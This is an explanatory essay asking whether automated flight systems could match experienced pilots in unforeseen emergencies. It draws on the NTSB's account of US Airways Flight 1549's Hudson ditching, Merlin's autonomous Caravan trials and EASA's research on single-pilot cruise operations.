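# Can automated systems match experienced pilots in emergencies they were never trained for?

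## What an automated pilot is and what makes an emergency new

An automated pilot is any system that flies an aircraft and chooses where it goes without a person deciding each step. Engineers have already automated most of an ordinary flight, and few people in aviation doubt that a computer can hold a course more exactly than a person. The dispute is about emergencies, especially those nobody foresaw. The usual test case is US Airways Flight 1549, the airliner whose crew landed on the Hudson River on 15 January 2009 after both engines lost thrust. Whether a computer could have recognised the river as a place to land, and landed there, depends partly on the kind of program and partly on what counts as a new situation.

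### Four kinds of automation

The oldest and commonest kind is the autopilot, which holds a path that someone has commanded. The crew selects a heading, a height or a stored route. The autopilot measures the difference between that target and what the aircraft is actually doing, and moves the control surfaces to shrink the difference. In a common design the correction is a weighted sum:

correction = a × (error now) + b × (error accumulated so far) + c × (rate at which the error is changing)

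Engineers choose the weights a, b and c in advance and usually make them vary with airspeed, because a given movement of a control surface has more effect when the aircraft flies faster. The sum does not account for where the commanded path leads, so an autopilot will follow the path accurately even into a mountain.

Envelope protection is flight software that stops the pilot's commands from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On Airbus's modern airliners, computers process the pilot's stick commands before they reach the control surfaces. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the wing normally reaches the steepest angle the software permits and does not stall. The software compares each command with a limit and reduces the command if it exceeds that limit, but it does not choose a destination.

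An emergency planner is a program that chooses where to land after a failure. It uses a model of the aircraft to search for landing places within reach and paths to them. Suppose an airliner loses all thrust 3,000 metres above the ground and has a glide ratio of 17 to 1, meaning that it travels 17 metres forward for each metre of height it loses. In still air, and ignoring the extra height lost in turns, it can reach anything within 51 kilometres. That area is its landing footprint. The planner finds the runways inside the footprint, computes a path to each, discards those where the aircraft would arrive too high, too low or too fast, and ranks the rest. In *Can automated systems deal with unique events?*, a 2015 thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, one anonymous contributor argued that computers have the advantage here because gliding is simple physics and airline pilots do not practise unpowered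 approaches in a Boeing 777. He offered no test of this, but the point about physics seems right as long as the model fits the aircraft.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from rules written by engineers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the controller's internal numbers over many examples or simulated flights until its outputs score well. Pages (2024), in *Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ*, separates training that finishes before installation from training that continues in service. He recommends that aviation start with models that finish training before installation and always give the same output for the same input, in functions where an error does limited harm. He also lists uncertainties about where the training data came from, whether the model generalises beyond them, and whether conditions later drift away from them.

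Only the learned controller has training data in the strict sense, but the other kinds rest on design assumptions, and an emergency can break those assumptions just as it can fall outside a data set. If torn metal adds drag to the gliding airliner described earlier and cuts its glide ratio from 17 to 12, the radius of its footprint falls to 36 kilometres and the area to about half. A planner that still uses 17 may pick runways that the aircraft cannot reach, and its output will look normal. An autopilot's weights are set for control surfaces of the usual size and strength. Envelope protection relies on accurate sensor readings, and false ones can make it block a command that the pilot needs. Engineers can write down such assumptions and check them one at a time, which is much harder to do with the gaps in a data set.

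An automated system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is approved to work. The concept came from self-driving cars, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing by camera. The operating domain of a whole aircraft may not match the range of data used to train its learned parts. Suppose a camera-based landing system is approved for paved runways in daylight, with visibility above five kilometres. A runway under fresh snow on a clear morning meets all of those conditions, but if the training images contained no snow, the aircraft is inside its operating domain and outside its training data. This mismatch is hard to prevent because, according to the same paper, engineers mostly use learned models for tasks that they cannot fully specify.

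### Three ways for an emergency to be new

Some emergencies are of a familiar type but more extreme than those seen before. For example, an engine might fail just after takeoff, which is routinely practiced in simulators, but in a crosswind ten knots stronger than in any test. The correct response is the usual one, but with larger control inputs. An autopilot's usual calculation still produces an answer, and a planner can put the measured wind into the same equations as before. This is extrapolation, which means giving an answer for a case outside the range of those already seen. It often works here because the right response changes with the wind in a regular way. At some wind speed, however, the rudder reaches its stop and can't correct any further.

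Other emergencies combine failures that engineers understand well individually. Suppose a flight has both a fuel leak and jammed flaps. The procedure for the leak is to land at the nearest airport. The procedure for jammed flaps is to find a long runway, because the plane must land faster, but the nearest airport has a short one. Each procedure is correct for its own failure, but the crew cannot follow both. A system that stores one response per failure cannot resolve this conflict. A planner that converts each failure into its effects, such as minutes of fuel left and metres of runway needed, can search for a runway that is close enough and long enough, provided the failures do not interact in a way its model omits.

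The hardest emergencies require an option or a goal that the programmers did not list. For example, a small airliner might lose all thrust over farmland with no runway within gliding range, but with an unfinished motorway two kilometres ahead that is straight, paved and empty. A planner whose database holds only runways cannot select the motorway. A faster computer would not help, because the program only ranks the candidates it has and returns the least bad one, without indicating that a better one exists outside the list. A goal can also be missing. If the programmers scored landings only by damage to the aircraft, the planner will choose a firm beach full of bathers over an empty marsh because the beach would damage the aircraft less.

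How new a case is therefore depends on how the designers described the world to the system. If they had supplied terrain maps and defined a landing place as any firm, flat strip without obstacles, the system would have treated the motorway as another candidate with unusual values. That definition would give the system many more places to consider, but somebody would still have to decide in advance what counts as firm, flat and clear. Pilots also work from what they already know, but their knowledge is much broader. Someone who has never made an off-airport landing (a landing on a field, road, river or other surface that is not a runway) still knows what a road is. Evidence is needed to tell whether a pilot would think of landing on one in the two or three minutes available.

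### How crews handle emergencies they know

Crews have a good deal of help with known emergencies. Computers check readings from sensors throughout the aircraft against set limits. When a reading crosses its limit, an alarm sounds and a central display shows a message, with the most urgent messages first. On many airliners the same display also shows the manufacturer's checklist for that failure, which is a short sequence of actions. Pilots know a few urgent actions by heart. For the rest, one pilot typically reads and acts while the other confirms. Pilots also rehearse engine failures, fires and losses of cabin pressure in simulators, commonly at checks every six months, until they can carry out the sequence readily.

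Some warnings leave the crew almost nothing to decide. When the collision-avoidance system detects another aircraft on a conflicting path, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the crew must comply. A contributor to the PPRuNe thread wanted the autopilot to follow the instruction directly, arguing that pilots usually fly the manoeuvre wrongly. Some Airbus types now fly it automatically.

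Most failures leave more to judgement than that. A single fault can set off a dozen messages, and someone has to work out which one is the cause. A sensor may be wrong. Two checklists may apply at once, or a checklist may take longer to finish than the aircraft can stay in the air. The captain usually still chooses where to land. When no checklist fits, the crew has to improvise, which here means acting well without a ready procedure. Another contributor to *Can automated systems deal with unique events?* saw the rare and the unexpected as his whole reason for being on board. Many European airlines teach a method for such moments called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. It helps the crew think in order, but they still have to come up with the options themselves.

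A similar division makes it possible to compare crews and machines piece by piece. An emergency contains five tasks:

1. Detect the failure, and establish what still works.
2. Keep control of the aircraft.
3. List the options for ending the flight.
4. Judge which of them are feasible.
5. Carry one out.

Keeping control continues throughout the other four tasks. A detection error undermines the tasks that follow it. If a planner's data lists a failed engine as working, it will compute a path to the wrong airport, however good its planning. Existing automation covers the five tasks unevenly. Warning systems detect failures, autopilots and envelope protection keep control, and an emergency planner judges feasibility and produces a path for an autopilot to fly. Whoever filled the planner's database did most of the work of listing the options, perhaps years before the flight.

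### Cockpit automation in late 2026

On an airliner in normal service, the autopilot and automatic throttle can fly from shortly after takeoff until the landing, and they can also land the aircraft at suitably equipped runways. Pilots normally perform the takeoff, set the flaps and landing gear, talk to air traffic control and decide on any change of destination. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that the automation works "within a narrowly defined scope". The handover is the moment when automation reaches the edge of that scope, stops flying and leaves the aircraft to the crew. For example, an autopilot that receives contradictory airspeed readings will typically disconnect. Garmin's Autoland, fitted to some small aircraft, selects an airport and lands there if the pilot can no longer fly. It is an automated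 pilot in the full sense, though it handles only a short list of situations.

The experimental systems are designed to handle the whole flight. One of the most closely followed is Merlin Pilot, which the Boston company Merlin has installed in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Trank (2024), in *Civil & Military Certification Programs*, calls it an "Advanced Autopilot and Communication System". He writes that it handles pitch, roll, yaw, trim, throttle, navigation and radio from takeoff to touchdown, and checks that the flaps and trim are set correctly for takeoff. New Atlas' *Autonomous aviation system aims for pilot-free cargo aircraft* lists its sensors as satellite positioning, inertial guidance, radar and radio altimeters.

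AOPA's *Merlin tests autonomy in Alaska* reports that Merlin's system made 25 flights there with a safety pilot aboard, and the company now claims hundreds of autonomous flights. Walsh's (2026) *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* describes the Caravan landing itself at the Wisconsin air show on 17 July 2026. CNN's reporter flew in it over Rhode Island and watched it interpret a mock controller's spoken instructions, answer by radio, and land in a slight crosswind. The test pilot had to say "Authorize" before one turn. These were planned demonstrations in a working aircraft, so they are decent evidence that the system can fly a normal flight but very little evidence of how it would handle an emergency.

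Little of Merlin's system is known to be a learned controller. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's aviation authority reviewed two components separately: the computer that directs the flight path, and the communication system that turns spoken instructions about heading, altitude and airspeed into commands for that computer. The machine learning question Merlin had to settle with the authority concerned the communication system's language processing. Merlin told investors in 2026 that its technology combines artificial intelligence with "traditional high-assurance flight controls". Trank's slides had forecast approval for the end of 2025, but both components were still one stage short of final compliance in August 2026, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

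Merlin claims more than this about unexpected events. In *Physical AI and the Future of Flight*, its chief executive, George (2026), writes that the system can reason through contingencies and that every flight adds to its training data. Earlier in the same essay, he writes that Merlin is still flight testing to prove the reasoning. The data from hundreds of uneventful flights also mostly teaches a system about uneventful flight. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Taps Merlin To Manage Autonomous Flight Contingencies* (2025) reports that Merlin signed an agreement with the US Air Force in October 2025 to research fault detection, recovery and replanning, which suggests that these abilities were unfinished then. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* lists handling failures and unusual conditions among the things the company still has to demonstrate.

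*Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) describes a harder trial, planned for Morocco early in the 2027 fiscal year under a $500,000 contract from US Africa Command. With no pilot aboard and no continuous control from the ground, the Caravan is to fly to a remote site, take on simulated patients and return. If it loses radio contact, it should continue along its authorised route. That is useful, but losing radio contact is a foreseen failure with a planned response.

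For civil flying, Merlin plans to keep a person in the cockpit. In Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026), Merlin's technology chief, Tim Burns, describes the approach as "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit", with the system taking over navigation, communication, repetitive tasks and monitoring. Airliners still fly with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied whether one pilot could be enough during the cruise, and concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with present cockpits.

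Developers are also working on tools to help crews weigh their options. FOR-DEC AI, from the firm Kairós Aeroespacial, was a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a tool for organising information, comparing options and identifying uncertainty. Under Kairós's approach, "the pilot remains the decision-maker."

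## What happened on US Airways Flight 1549

US Airways Flight 1549 left New York's LaGuardia Airport for Charlotte, North Carolina, on the afternoon of 15 January 2009, with 155 people aboard an Airbus A320. Less than two minutes after takeoff, it hit a flock of Canada geese and lost nearly all its thrust. About three and a half minutes later, it came down on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured. The fullest account is *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It includes a transcript of the cockpit recording that gives the time of almost everything the crew said.

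The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had 19,663 flying hours. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had 15,643, but only 37 of them in the A320, because he had qualified on the type two weeks earlier. They were on their first trip together. Skiles was flying the takeoff and Sullenberger was monitoring. At 15:26:37, half a minute before the bird strike, Sullenberger remarked on the view of the Hudson. The river was therefore in plain sight before the emergency, though little else can be concluded from the remark.

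### From the birds to the river

The geese struck at 2,818 feet (about 860 metres) above the ground, roughly 4.5 miles from LaGuardia. Each engine took in at least two birds of about 8 pounds, and one bird went into each engine's core, where the fuel burns. The left engine's fan slowed from 82 to 35 per cent of full speed and the right engine's to 15 per cent. The aircraft's momentum carried it up to about 3,060 feet before it descended. The table sorts the main events by the five tasks involved in handling an emergency; "detect" includes working out what still works.

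| Time | Event | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:10 | Captain says "birds"; the impact follows a second later | Detect |
| 15:27:15 | Captain says that both engines are losing speed | Detect |
| 15:27:18 | Captain switches on engine ignition | Detect |
| 15:27:21 | Captain starts the auxiliary power unit | Keep control |
| 15:27:23 | Captain takes over the flying | Keep control |
| 15:27:33 | Captain makes the distress call and says they are turning back to LaGuardia | List options |
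| 15:27:50 | First officer begins the checklist for failure of both engines | Detect |
| 15:28:05 | Controller offers runway 13 at LaGuardia | List options |
| 15:28:10 | Captain answers "unable" and says they may end up in the Hudson | Judge, list options |
| 15:28:49 | Captain doubts they can reach any runway and asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey | Judge, list options |
| 15:29:03 | Captain agrees to try Teterboro | Judge |
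| 15:29:11 | Captain tells the passengers to brace | Carry out |
| 15:29:25 | Captain rejects Teterboro | Judge |
| 15:29:28 | Captain names the Hudson as the destination | Judge |
| 15:29:45 | Captain calls for flaps | Carry out |
| 15:30:43 | Aircraft touches the water | Carry out |

Sullenberger knew within about four seconds that both engines were failing, but neither pilot could know that the damage was beyond remedy. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds of a very short descent trying to restart engines that had never stopped burning fuel. In doing so, he switched the left engine off for ten seconds while its core was still turning at 83 per cent. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such damage under time pressure, and noted that no engine then on the market could do it for them. The US Navy had demonstrated technology for diagnosing engine damage on a fighter engine,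 in a project begun in 1998, but the funding ran out. An automated pilot in the same aircraft would have had the same sensors, so it too would have detected the low thrust without being able to determine whether thrust could be restored.

The crew did worst at holding speed. Sullenberger meant to fly at the best gliding speed, about 223 knots before he lowered the flaps, but the flight recorder shows that his speed varied and fell from about 220 to 180 knots over that period. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall, although he told investigators he thought he had stayed safely above it. The NTSB attributed this partly to workload and stress. Autopilots routinely hold a set speed, so this part of the flight counts against the crew in a comparison with automation.

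The controller responded quickly and well, offering three different runways at LaGuardia, then one at Teterboro and finally one at Newark, but he offered only runways. The captain added the river. He first mentioned it 59 seconds after the bird strike, while he was still considering airports, and committed to it 77 seconds later. The transcript therefore shows that he named the river early as a fallback and then ruled out the alternatives, rather than choosing it in a single flash of insight, as is popularly believed.

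### Procedure and judgement

Much of what the crew did came from training and manuals. The loss of both engines was one of six exceptions for which the crew had to use a printed handbook instead of the checklist on the display. Skiles, who had recently finished his training course, recognised the exception at once. Sullenberger, the captain, said Skiles already had the checklist out when he asked for it. The pilots also followed standard practice in handing over control ("my aircraft", "your aircraft") and in dividing the work, with one flying and talking to the controller while the other read the checklist and carried out its steps.

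The checklist fitted the situation badly. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet because it reasoned that its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude and a double failure would most likely happen there. The company told investigators that it had not considered writing one for low altitude. The checklist was three pages long, and its three parts covered restarting the engines, what to do after a restart or without one, and a forced landing or ditching. The restart procedure required a speed of 300 knots, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. The third part required pilots to set the aircraft up for ditching before it descended through 3,000 feet, which was almost exactly the highest altitude Flight 1549 reached.

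*Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, lists the crew as having completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part of the dual-engine-failure checklist and none in the other two parts. That count is generous because it includes one step where the pilots could only agree that they did not have the speed it called for.

Pilots' training didn't cover a double engine failure at low altitude either. In US Airways' simulator exercise, both engines failed at 25,000 feet and the exercise ended when the crew restarted one of them, usually between 8,000 and 10,000 feet, so no crew had to land without thrust. Ditching was taught in a classroom presentation that used a checklist assuming at least one working engine. The NTSB asked other American airlines that flew the A320, and none of them trained for a double failure at low altitude. The situation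 was therefore new to both the pilots and the people who wrote their procedures, although every element of it was familiar.

Landing on water was already an option in the crew's procedures. The fourth step of the checklist was to work out the best place for a forced landing or ditching, and the airline's manuals contained some general advice about ditching without power. The crew still had to choose a particular stretch of water and decide to use it, but that took less improvisation than inventing the idea of a water landing. This matters for any comparison with a machine, because a designer could also include ditching in a program's list of options in advance.

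Three decisions departed from the written order or went beyond it. The first was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity when the engines cannot. Sullenberger did this about ten seconds after the bird strike, before Skiles had read out any of the checklist. The step is eleventh on the checklist, and a crew that followed the list in order would never have reached it. According to the FAA, Sullenberger knew that the unit would supply electrical power and also air for an assisted restart. The NTSB called the step critical because without it the flight computers would have left their normal mode and the aircraft would have lost its protection against stalling.

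This is good evidence that an experienced pilot's knowledge of the aircraft can beat a written procedure, but weaker evidence that a machine could not have done the same. "If both engines lose thrust, start the auxiliary unit" is a one-line rule, but nobody had written it for low altitude before 2009. The NTSB later recommended that checklist designers consider the order of critical items, using this step as its example.

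The second decision was the flap setting. Flaps extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed, but they also add drag. The ditching section of the checklist specified setting 3. At 15:30:17 Skiles reported that the flaps were at 2 and asked Sullenberger whether he wanted more, and he said no. Sullenberger later explained that setting 3 would have increased the drag without lowering the stalling speed much. He worried about having enough energy left to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. In his experience setting 2 also held the nose slightly higher. The NTSB pointed out that setting 3 would have allowed a slower approach, but it judged his choice reasonable given how little guidance existed.

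A collision alert sounded as the aircraft passed close above a helicopter. From 15:29:15 onwards, the ground-proximity system issued 15 alerts, ending with a repeated instruction to pull up, which an aircraft without thrust cannot do for long. According to the FAA, the pilots had too much to do to respond and chose to disregard the alerts.

### Why the captain did not turn back

Sullenberger's first stated plan was to return to LaGuardia, but he gave it up within 40 seconds. In interviews he called a return an "irrevocable choice". He based his decision on what would happen if he was wrong.

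A gliding airliner cannot regain the height it loses. To reach LaGuardia, Sullenberger would have had to turn, which uses up height, and then fly over some of the most densely built land in the world. If he found halfway that he was too low, he would no longer be able to reach the river and would have nowhere else to land. Before committing to a runway, he wanted to be sure that he would touch down neither short nor long, that he could line up with the runway and stay on it, and that he would not hit so hard that the landing gear collapsed and started a fire. He had to get all of these right. The river left more room for error. He described it as "long enough, smooth enough, and wide enough", and a pilot who misjudged the glide by half a mile along its length would still come down on water.

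The argument seems sound, and an engineer could restate it as a decision rule that compares the consequences of missing each target. The NTSB added that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan and put people on the ground at risk.

Sullenberger gave these reasons afterwards, and the recording contains hardly any discussion of the choice. He said that there was no time to talk through every part of it, and that he and Skiles worked "almost intuitively". The reasons may therefore be a fair reconstruction of what he thought, or a tidier version of it. It is also unclear how much of a choice he had. The board's staff said that the crew had options and chose the water, but one board member, Robert Sumwalt, disagreed in a separate statement. He argued that the crew "reacted to their only viable option" and that 75 seconds was too short to call the landing planned. If Sumwalt is right, the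 captain deserves credit for recognising so soon that the runways were out of reach, since comparing the options after that was easy.

### The investigators' simulations

In April 2009, a group from the NTSB, Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau spent three days in Toulouse using two A320 simulators to test whether the plane could have reached a runway. They reproduced the flight as closely as they could, including the wind, temperature, weight and path up to the bird strike. The simulator pilots knew exactly what was going to happen. They first made normal landings at LaGuardia, all successful.

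For the return to an airport, pilots flew 20 runs from a point just before the loss of thrust, turning towards a runway immediately afterwards. The investigators discarded five because of bad data or simulator faults. The other 15 came out as follows:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

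In one further run, the attempt to return to runway 13 failed after the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and decide.

Both sides of the later argument have claimed more than so few runs can show. With eight successes in 15, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 27 to 79 per cent. Runway 13 looks easier than runway 22, but if the two were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in runway 13's favour about one time in five. The single delayed run shows very little, because a manoeuvre that usually works will sometimes fail on the first try.

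The runs show that a pilot who turned at once could have reached a runway, but that even forewarned pilots missed it about half the time. Any delay would have made things worse, because the aircraft was flying away from LaGuardia. The 35-second allowance was not especially long, since Sullenberger took 22 seconds to announce that he was turning back and nearly a minute to conclude that he could not. Together, these facts support the NTSB's conclusion that the river offered the best chance of survival more than the one failed run does. A missed runway in Queens would probably have killed people on the aircraft and on the ground. The runs did not test how other crews would have fared without a briefing.

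The 35 seconds are the time people need to recognise a failure and decide what to do. An automated pilot could in principle cut most of that delay, which would bring it closer to the pilots who turned immediately. Researchers have since reconstructed the flight on computers to see what such a program might have achieved. But the program would have had to treat the loss of thrust as permanent within seconds, and the engine sensors could not show whether it was.

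The investigators also tested the water landing. Pilots started 1,500 feet above the river at 200 knots and tried to touch down at a descent angle of only 0.5 degrees, the target that matched Airbus's assumptions for ditching certification. After two runs were discarded, 12 remained, four at each of three flap settings. In 11 of them the aircraft came down too steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 itself touched down at 3.4 degrees. Even with only 12 runs, the result is lopsided enough that it would be very surprising if pilots could normally meet the target.

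An Airbus test pilot made the only successful attempt, at 0.2 degrees. He approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water using the radar altimeter, and let the aircraft slow until it settled. The technique requires holding a precise height by instrument, which computers do well, although only people flew in these tests. The regulator had approved the A320 for ditching without checking whether pilots could meet the target with no engine power. In effect, the engineers had designed for a landing that hardly any pilot could make. The captain's actual landing was survivable but not especially gentle.

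### Envelope protection in the last 150 feet

The captain and the flight software were both controlling the aircraft at the end of the flight. An Airbus simulation of the descent indicated that the A320's envelope protection was active from 150 feet down to the water because the aircraft was so slow. Sullenberger began pulling back on the stick at about 100 feet and had it fully back about two seconds before touchdown.

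The nose did not rise as far as the captain commanded. At touchdown the wing's angle of attack was 13 to 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5 for that weight and flap setting. In certain conditions, features in the software soften the pilot's nose-up commands before the aircraft reaches the maximum, and in the simulation they did so below 100 feet. The FAA says the protection "inhibited the flare". The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 that Airbus had assumed. The impact broke open the rear fuselage, and the water that came in made the rear exits and their rafts unusable.

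The NTSB found that the software worked as designed and allowed the captain to pull the stick all the way back with no risk of a stall. A stall at 50 feet could have been far worse than a hard landing, so it would be unfair to conclude that he would have done better without the software. The board traced the trouble to the low approach speed, which had brought the aircraft into the protected range and left it with too little energy to flare properly.

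A different automated feature helped to hide that low speed. The A320 has a spoken low-energy warning, but it never sounded because Airbus had ranked ground-proximity alerts above it, and those were sounding almost continuously. The separate ditching checklist included a step to switch off the ground-proximity alerts. Airbus left that step out when it added ditching procedures to the double-failure checklist in 2005, though the crew would not have had time to reach it anyway. Engineers had ranked the warnings and designed the stick response sensibly for the emergencies they had in mind, but both caused problems here because those emergencies did not include a slow, powerless descent towards water. Pilots did not know about the stick response because Airbus's training did not cover it.

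### The part played by luck

The NTSB wrote that the success of the ditching "mostly resulted from a series of fortuitous circumstances", including the crew's great experience. Visibility was ten miles, and both pilots judged the distance to the airports largely by eye. The investigators thought a proper touchdown on water would be very hard to achieve at night. The river was also calm. The board reviewed tests with models of another airliner, in which rough water broke the fuselage in every landing against the swell and in seven out of ten landings along it.

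The aircraft also happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, which the route to Charlotte did not require. About 64 people used its two forward slide-rafts. Most of the others stood on the wings, where many were in water up to their waists within two minutes. The water was at 41°F (5°C), and cold shock can kill within three to five minutes, according to medical literature cited by the NTSB. The first ferry arrived from a nearby terminal about four minutes after touchdown, and six more followed within minutes. The NTSB concluded that some of those aboard would probably have drowned if there had been no vessels nearby.

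## The main positions and where they part

People who agree on the facts of Flight 1549 still draw different lessons from it. Pilots' associations argue that an airliner needs two experienced pilots in the cockpit because nobody can predict everything that will go wrong. Developers of automated flight, and some writers on aviation, argue that a computer would recognise a failure and estimate distances faster than a crew. Some researchers take a middle view, in which the computer works out which options are possible and the captain chooses among them.

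### The case for the pilots

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) is a union representing over 80,000 pilots at 42 American and Canadian airlines. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* that technology will "never be a substitute for the pilots on an aircraft". He called two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature of every airline flight. ALPA re-elected him in October 2026, and the union plans to keep opposing single-pilot airliners, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*.

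The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) made a similar argument in 2025 to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. IFALPA welcomed automation as an extra layer of safety for two pilots, but said it cannot make up for a missing pilot.

Statements like these omit most of the argument, which is that designers have limited time and imagination, so they will overlook some failures and some responses. A human pilot is also unprepared for those cases, but one who knows why a runway is a good place to land can reason by analogy and notice that another surface is good for the same reasons.

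The best-known example is Sullenberger's account of Flight 1549. At the NTSB's public hearing in June 2009, he described judging the distance to LaGuardia from landmarks outside his left window. He had then chosen the river for its length, width and smoothness, which are also the qualities that make a runway usable.

In his testimony, Sullenberger described how he made his decision, but he did not claim that a machine could never do the same. He has openly sided with pilots' associations on the number of pilots, and in 2018 he opposed a proposal in the US Congress to fund research into single-pilot cargo aircraft.

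Jerry Gregoire, who founded the flight-simulator company Redbird, goes further and says that computers will never replace pilots. AVweb's *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?*, a column critical of his view, reports that he appeals to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This gives Gregoire's claim little support, because an engineer only has to show that one particular program finishes in time, and can do so by limiting how often each loop may repeat. For example, a planner that checks 40 runways and spends at most a hundredth of a second on each will finish within 0.4 seconds. The theorem also gives no reason to think that people can do what programs cannot.

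Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos*, a January 2026 opinion piece from the Dominican Republic, points out that pilots share the passengers' interest in arriving safely. That gives them a strong reason to keep looking for a way out when the procedures offer none. It may also help with goals that nobody wrote down, since a captain does not need a rule to know that the people on the ground matter. But a pilot who wants to survive still has to work out how far the aircraft will glide, and fear can make people worse at that. Programmers can also give survival as much weight as they like when they decide how an automated planner scores its options, so the pilot's stake seems to matter mostly where the scoring has left something out.

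The pilots' associations mainly argue that two pilots check each other, so each can catch what the other has misread or forgotten. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit made this case in 2022, according to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*. The union warned that a lone pilot has far more work in a critical situation, and that for the foreseeable future no system could make up for the loss of the only person in the cockpit.

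A second pilot can occasionally endanger a flight. AFP's *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly* (2026) reports an allegation by Israeli officials that a flydubai co-pilot suddenly attacked his captain on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. This challenges the view that a second pilot is purely a safeguard, but it offers little support for single-pilot flying, because a lone pilot who meant harm would have nobody beside him to resist.

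### One pilot in cruise

The dispute over crew numbers became practical in 2017. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA that year to review whether one pilot could fly an airliner on commercial routes, and Airbus said some of its aircraft would have the necessary technology by 2025. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, a plan to leave one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight.

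The main argument for flying with fewer pilots is that it would save money. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that some can rest. Diario Libre puts pilots at up to a tenth of an airline's total costs and estimates that an airline with many long flights, such as Iberia or United, could save 2 to 3 per cent. Supporters add that very little happens in cruise, and that cockpit crews have already shrunk from five people in the 1950s to two. Tony Lucas, a Qantas captain who leads an Australian pilots' association, replies that when things go wrong they go wrong quickly, and that the idea's supporters don't fly these aircraft every day.

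*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents a study commissioned by EASA and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study examined a plan in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other sleeps, for up to two and a half hours at a time, with both in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. It drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen doubted even the financial case, because they saw no sign that regulators would relax the limits on pilots' hours and expected no savings without that change.

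The cross-check was the hardest thing to replace. The researchers thought an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that could check every decision. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one of the experiments, which examined workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and during failures. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill and the pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and the two worked through the FOR-DEC steps together. The example is telling, but it is one error by one pilot, and two-pilot crews sometimes choose badly too.

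Other problems concerned the pilots' health and alertness. A simulation study that Rutten and colleagues cite found that pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague in the next seat has fallen ill. The sensors Rutten and colleagues examined were less accurate than a human colleague, especially when the pilot was impaired but still conscious. Pilots can also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the experiment, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this difficult, and several considered it unrealistic, particularly when the woken pilot was the captain. A lone pilot would also need a new way to cope with sudden shock, because existing methods rely on a colleague's help.

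When an engine caught fire soon after one pilot's rest was interrupted, crews performed no worse than crews who had been together throughout. This result appeared to favour the plan, but the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not measure how a pilot copes alone. It also involved few participants.

The report concluded that nobody can currently show that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. The researchers could not estimate how much the systems being developed by aircraft manufacturers would help, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. The conclusion doesn't show that one pilot is more dangerous, but it is still a good reason to refuse permission, because people who want to remove a safeguard should have to show that they can replace it.

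The pilots' associations treated the conclusion as a vindication. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, they called it no surprise, and Mediafax's *Planurile pentru avioane comerciale cu un singur pilot* reports that European associations described it as a reality check. In its paper for the 2025 assembly, IFALPA cited the study but doubted that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. That goes beyond the study, which addressed only what is possible now. The European Cockpit Association was more cautious and, according to FLYER, considered the idea stalled for the time being. EASA has left the question open. It wants airlines to use new cockpit technology with two pilots first, and would consider smaller crews only if the resulting data showed a safety benefit.

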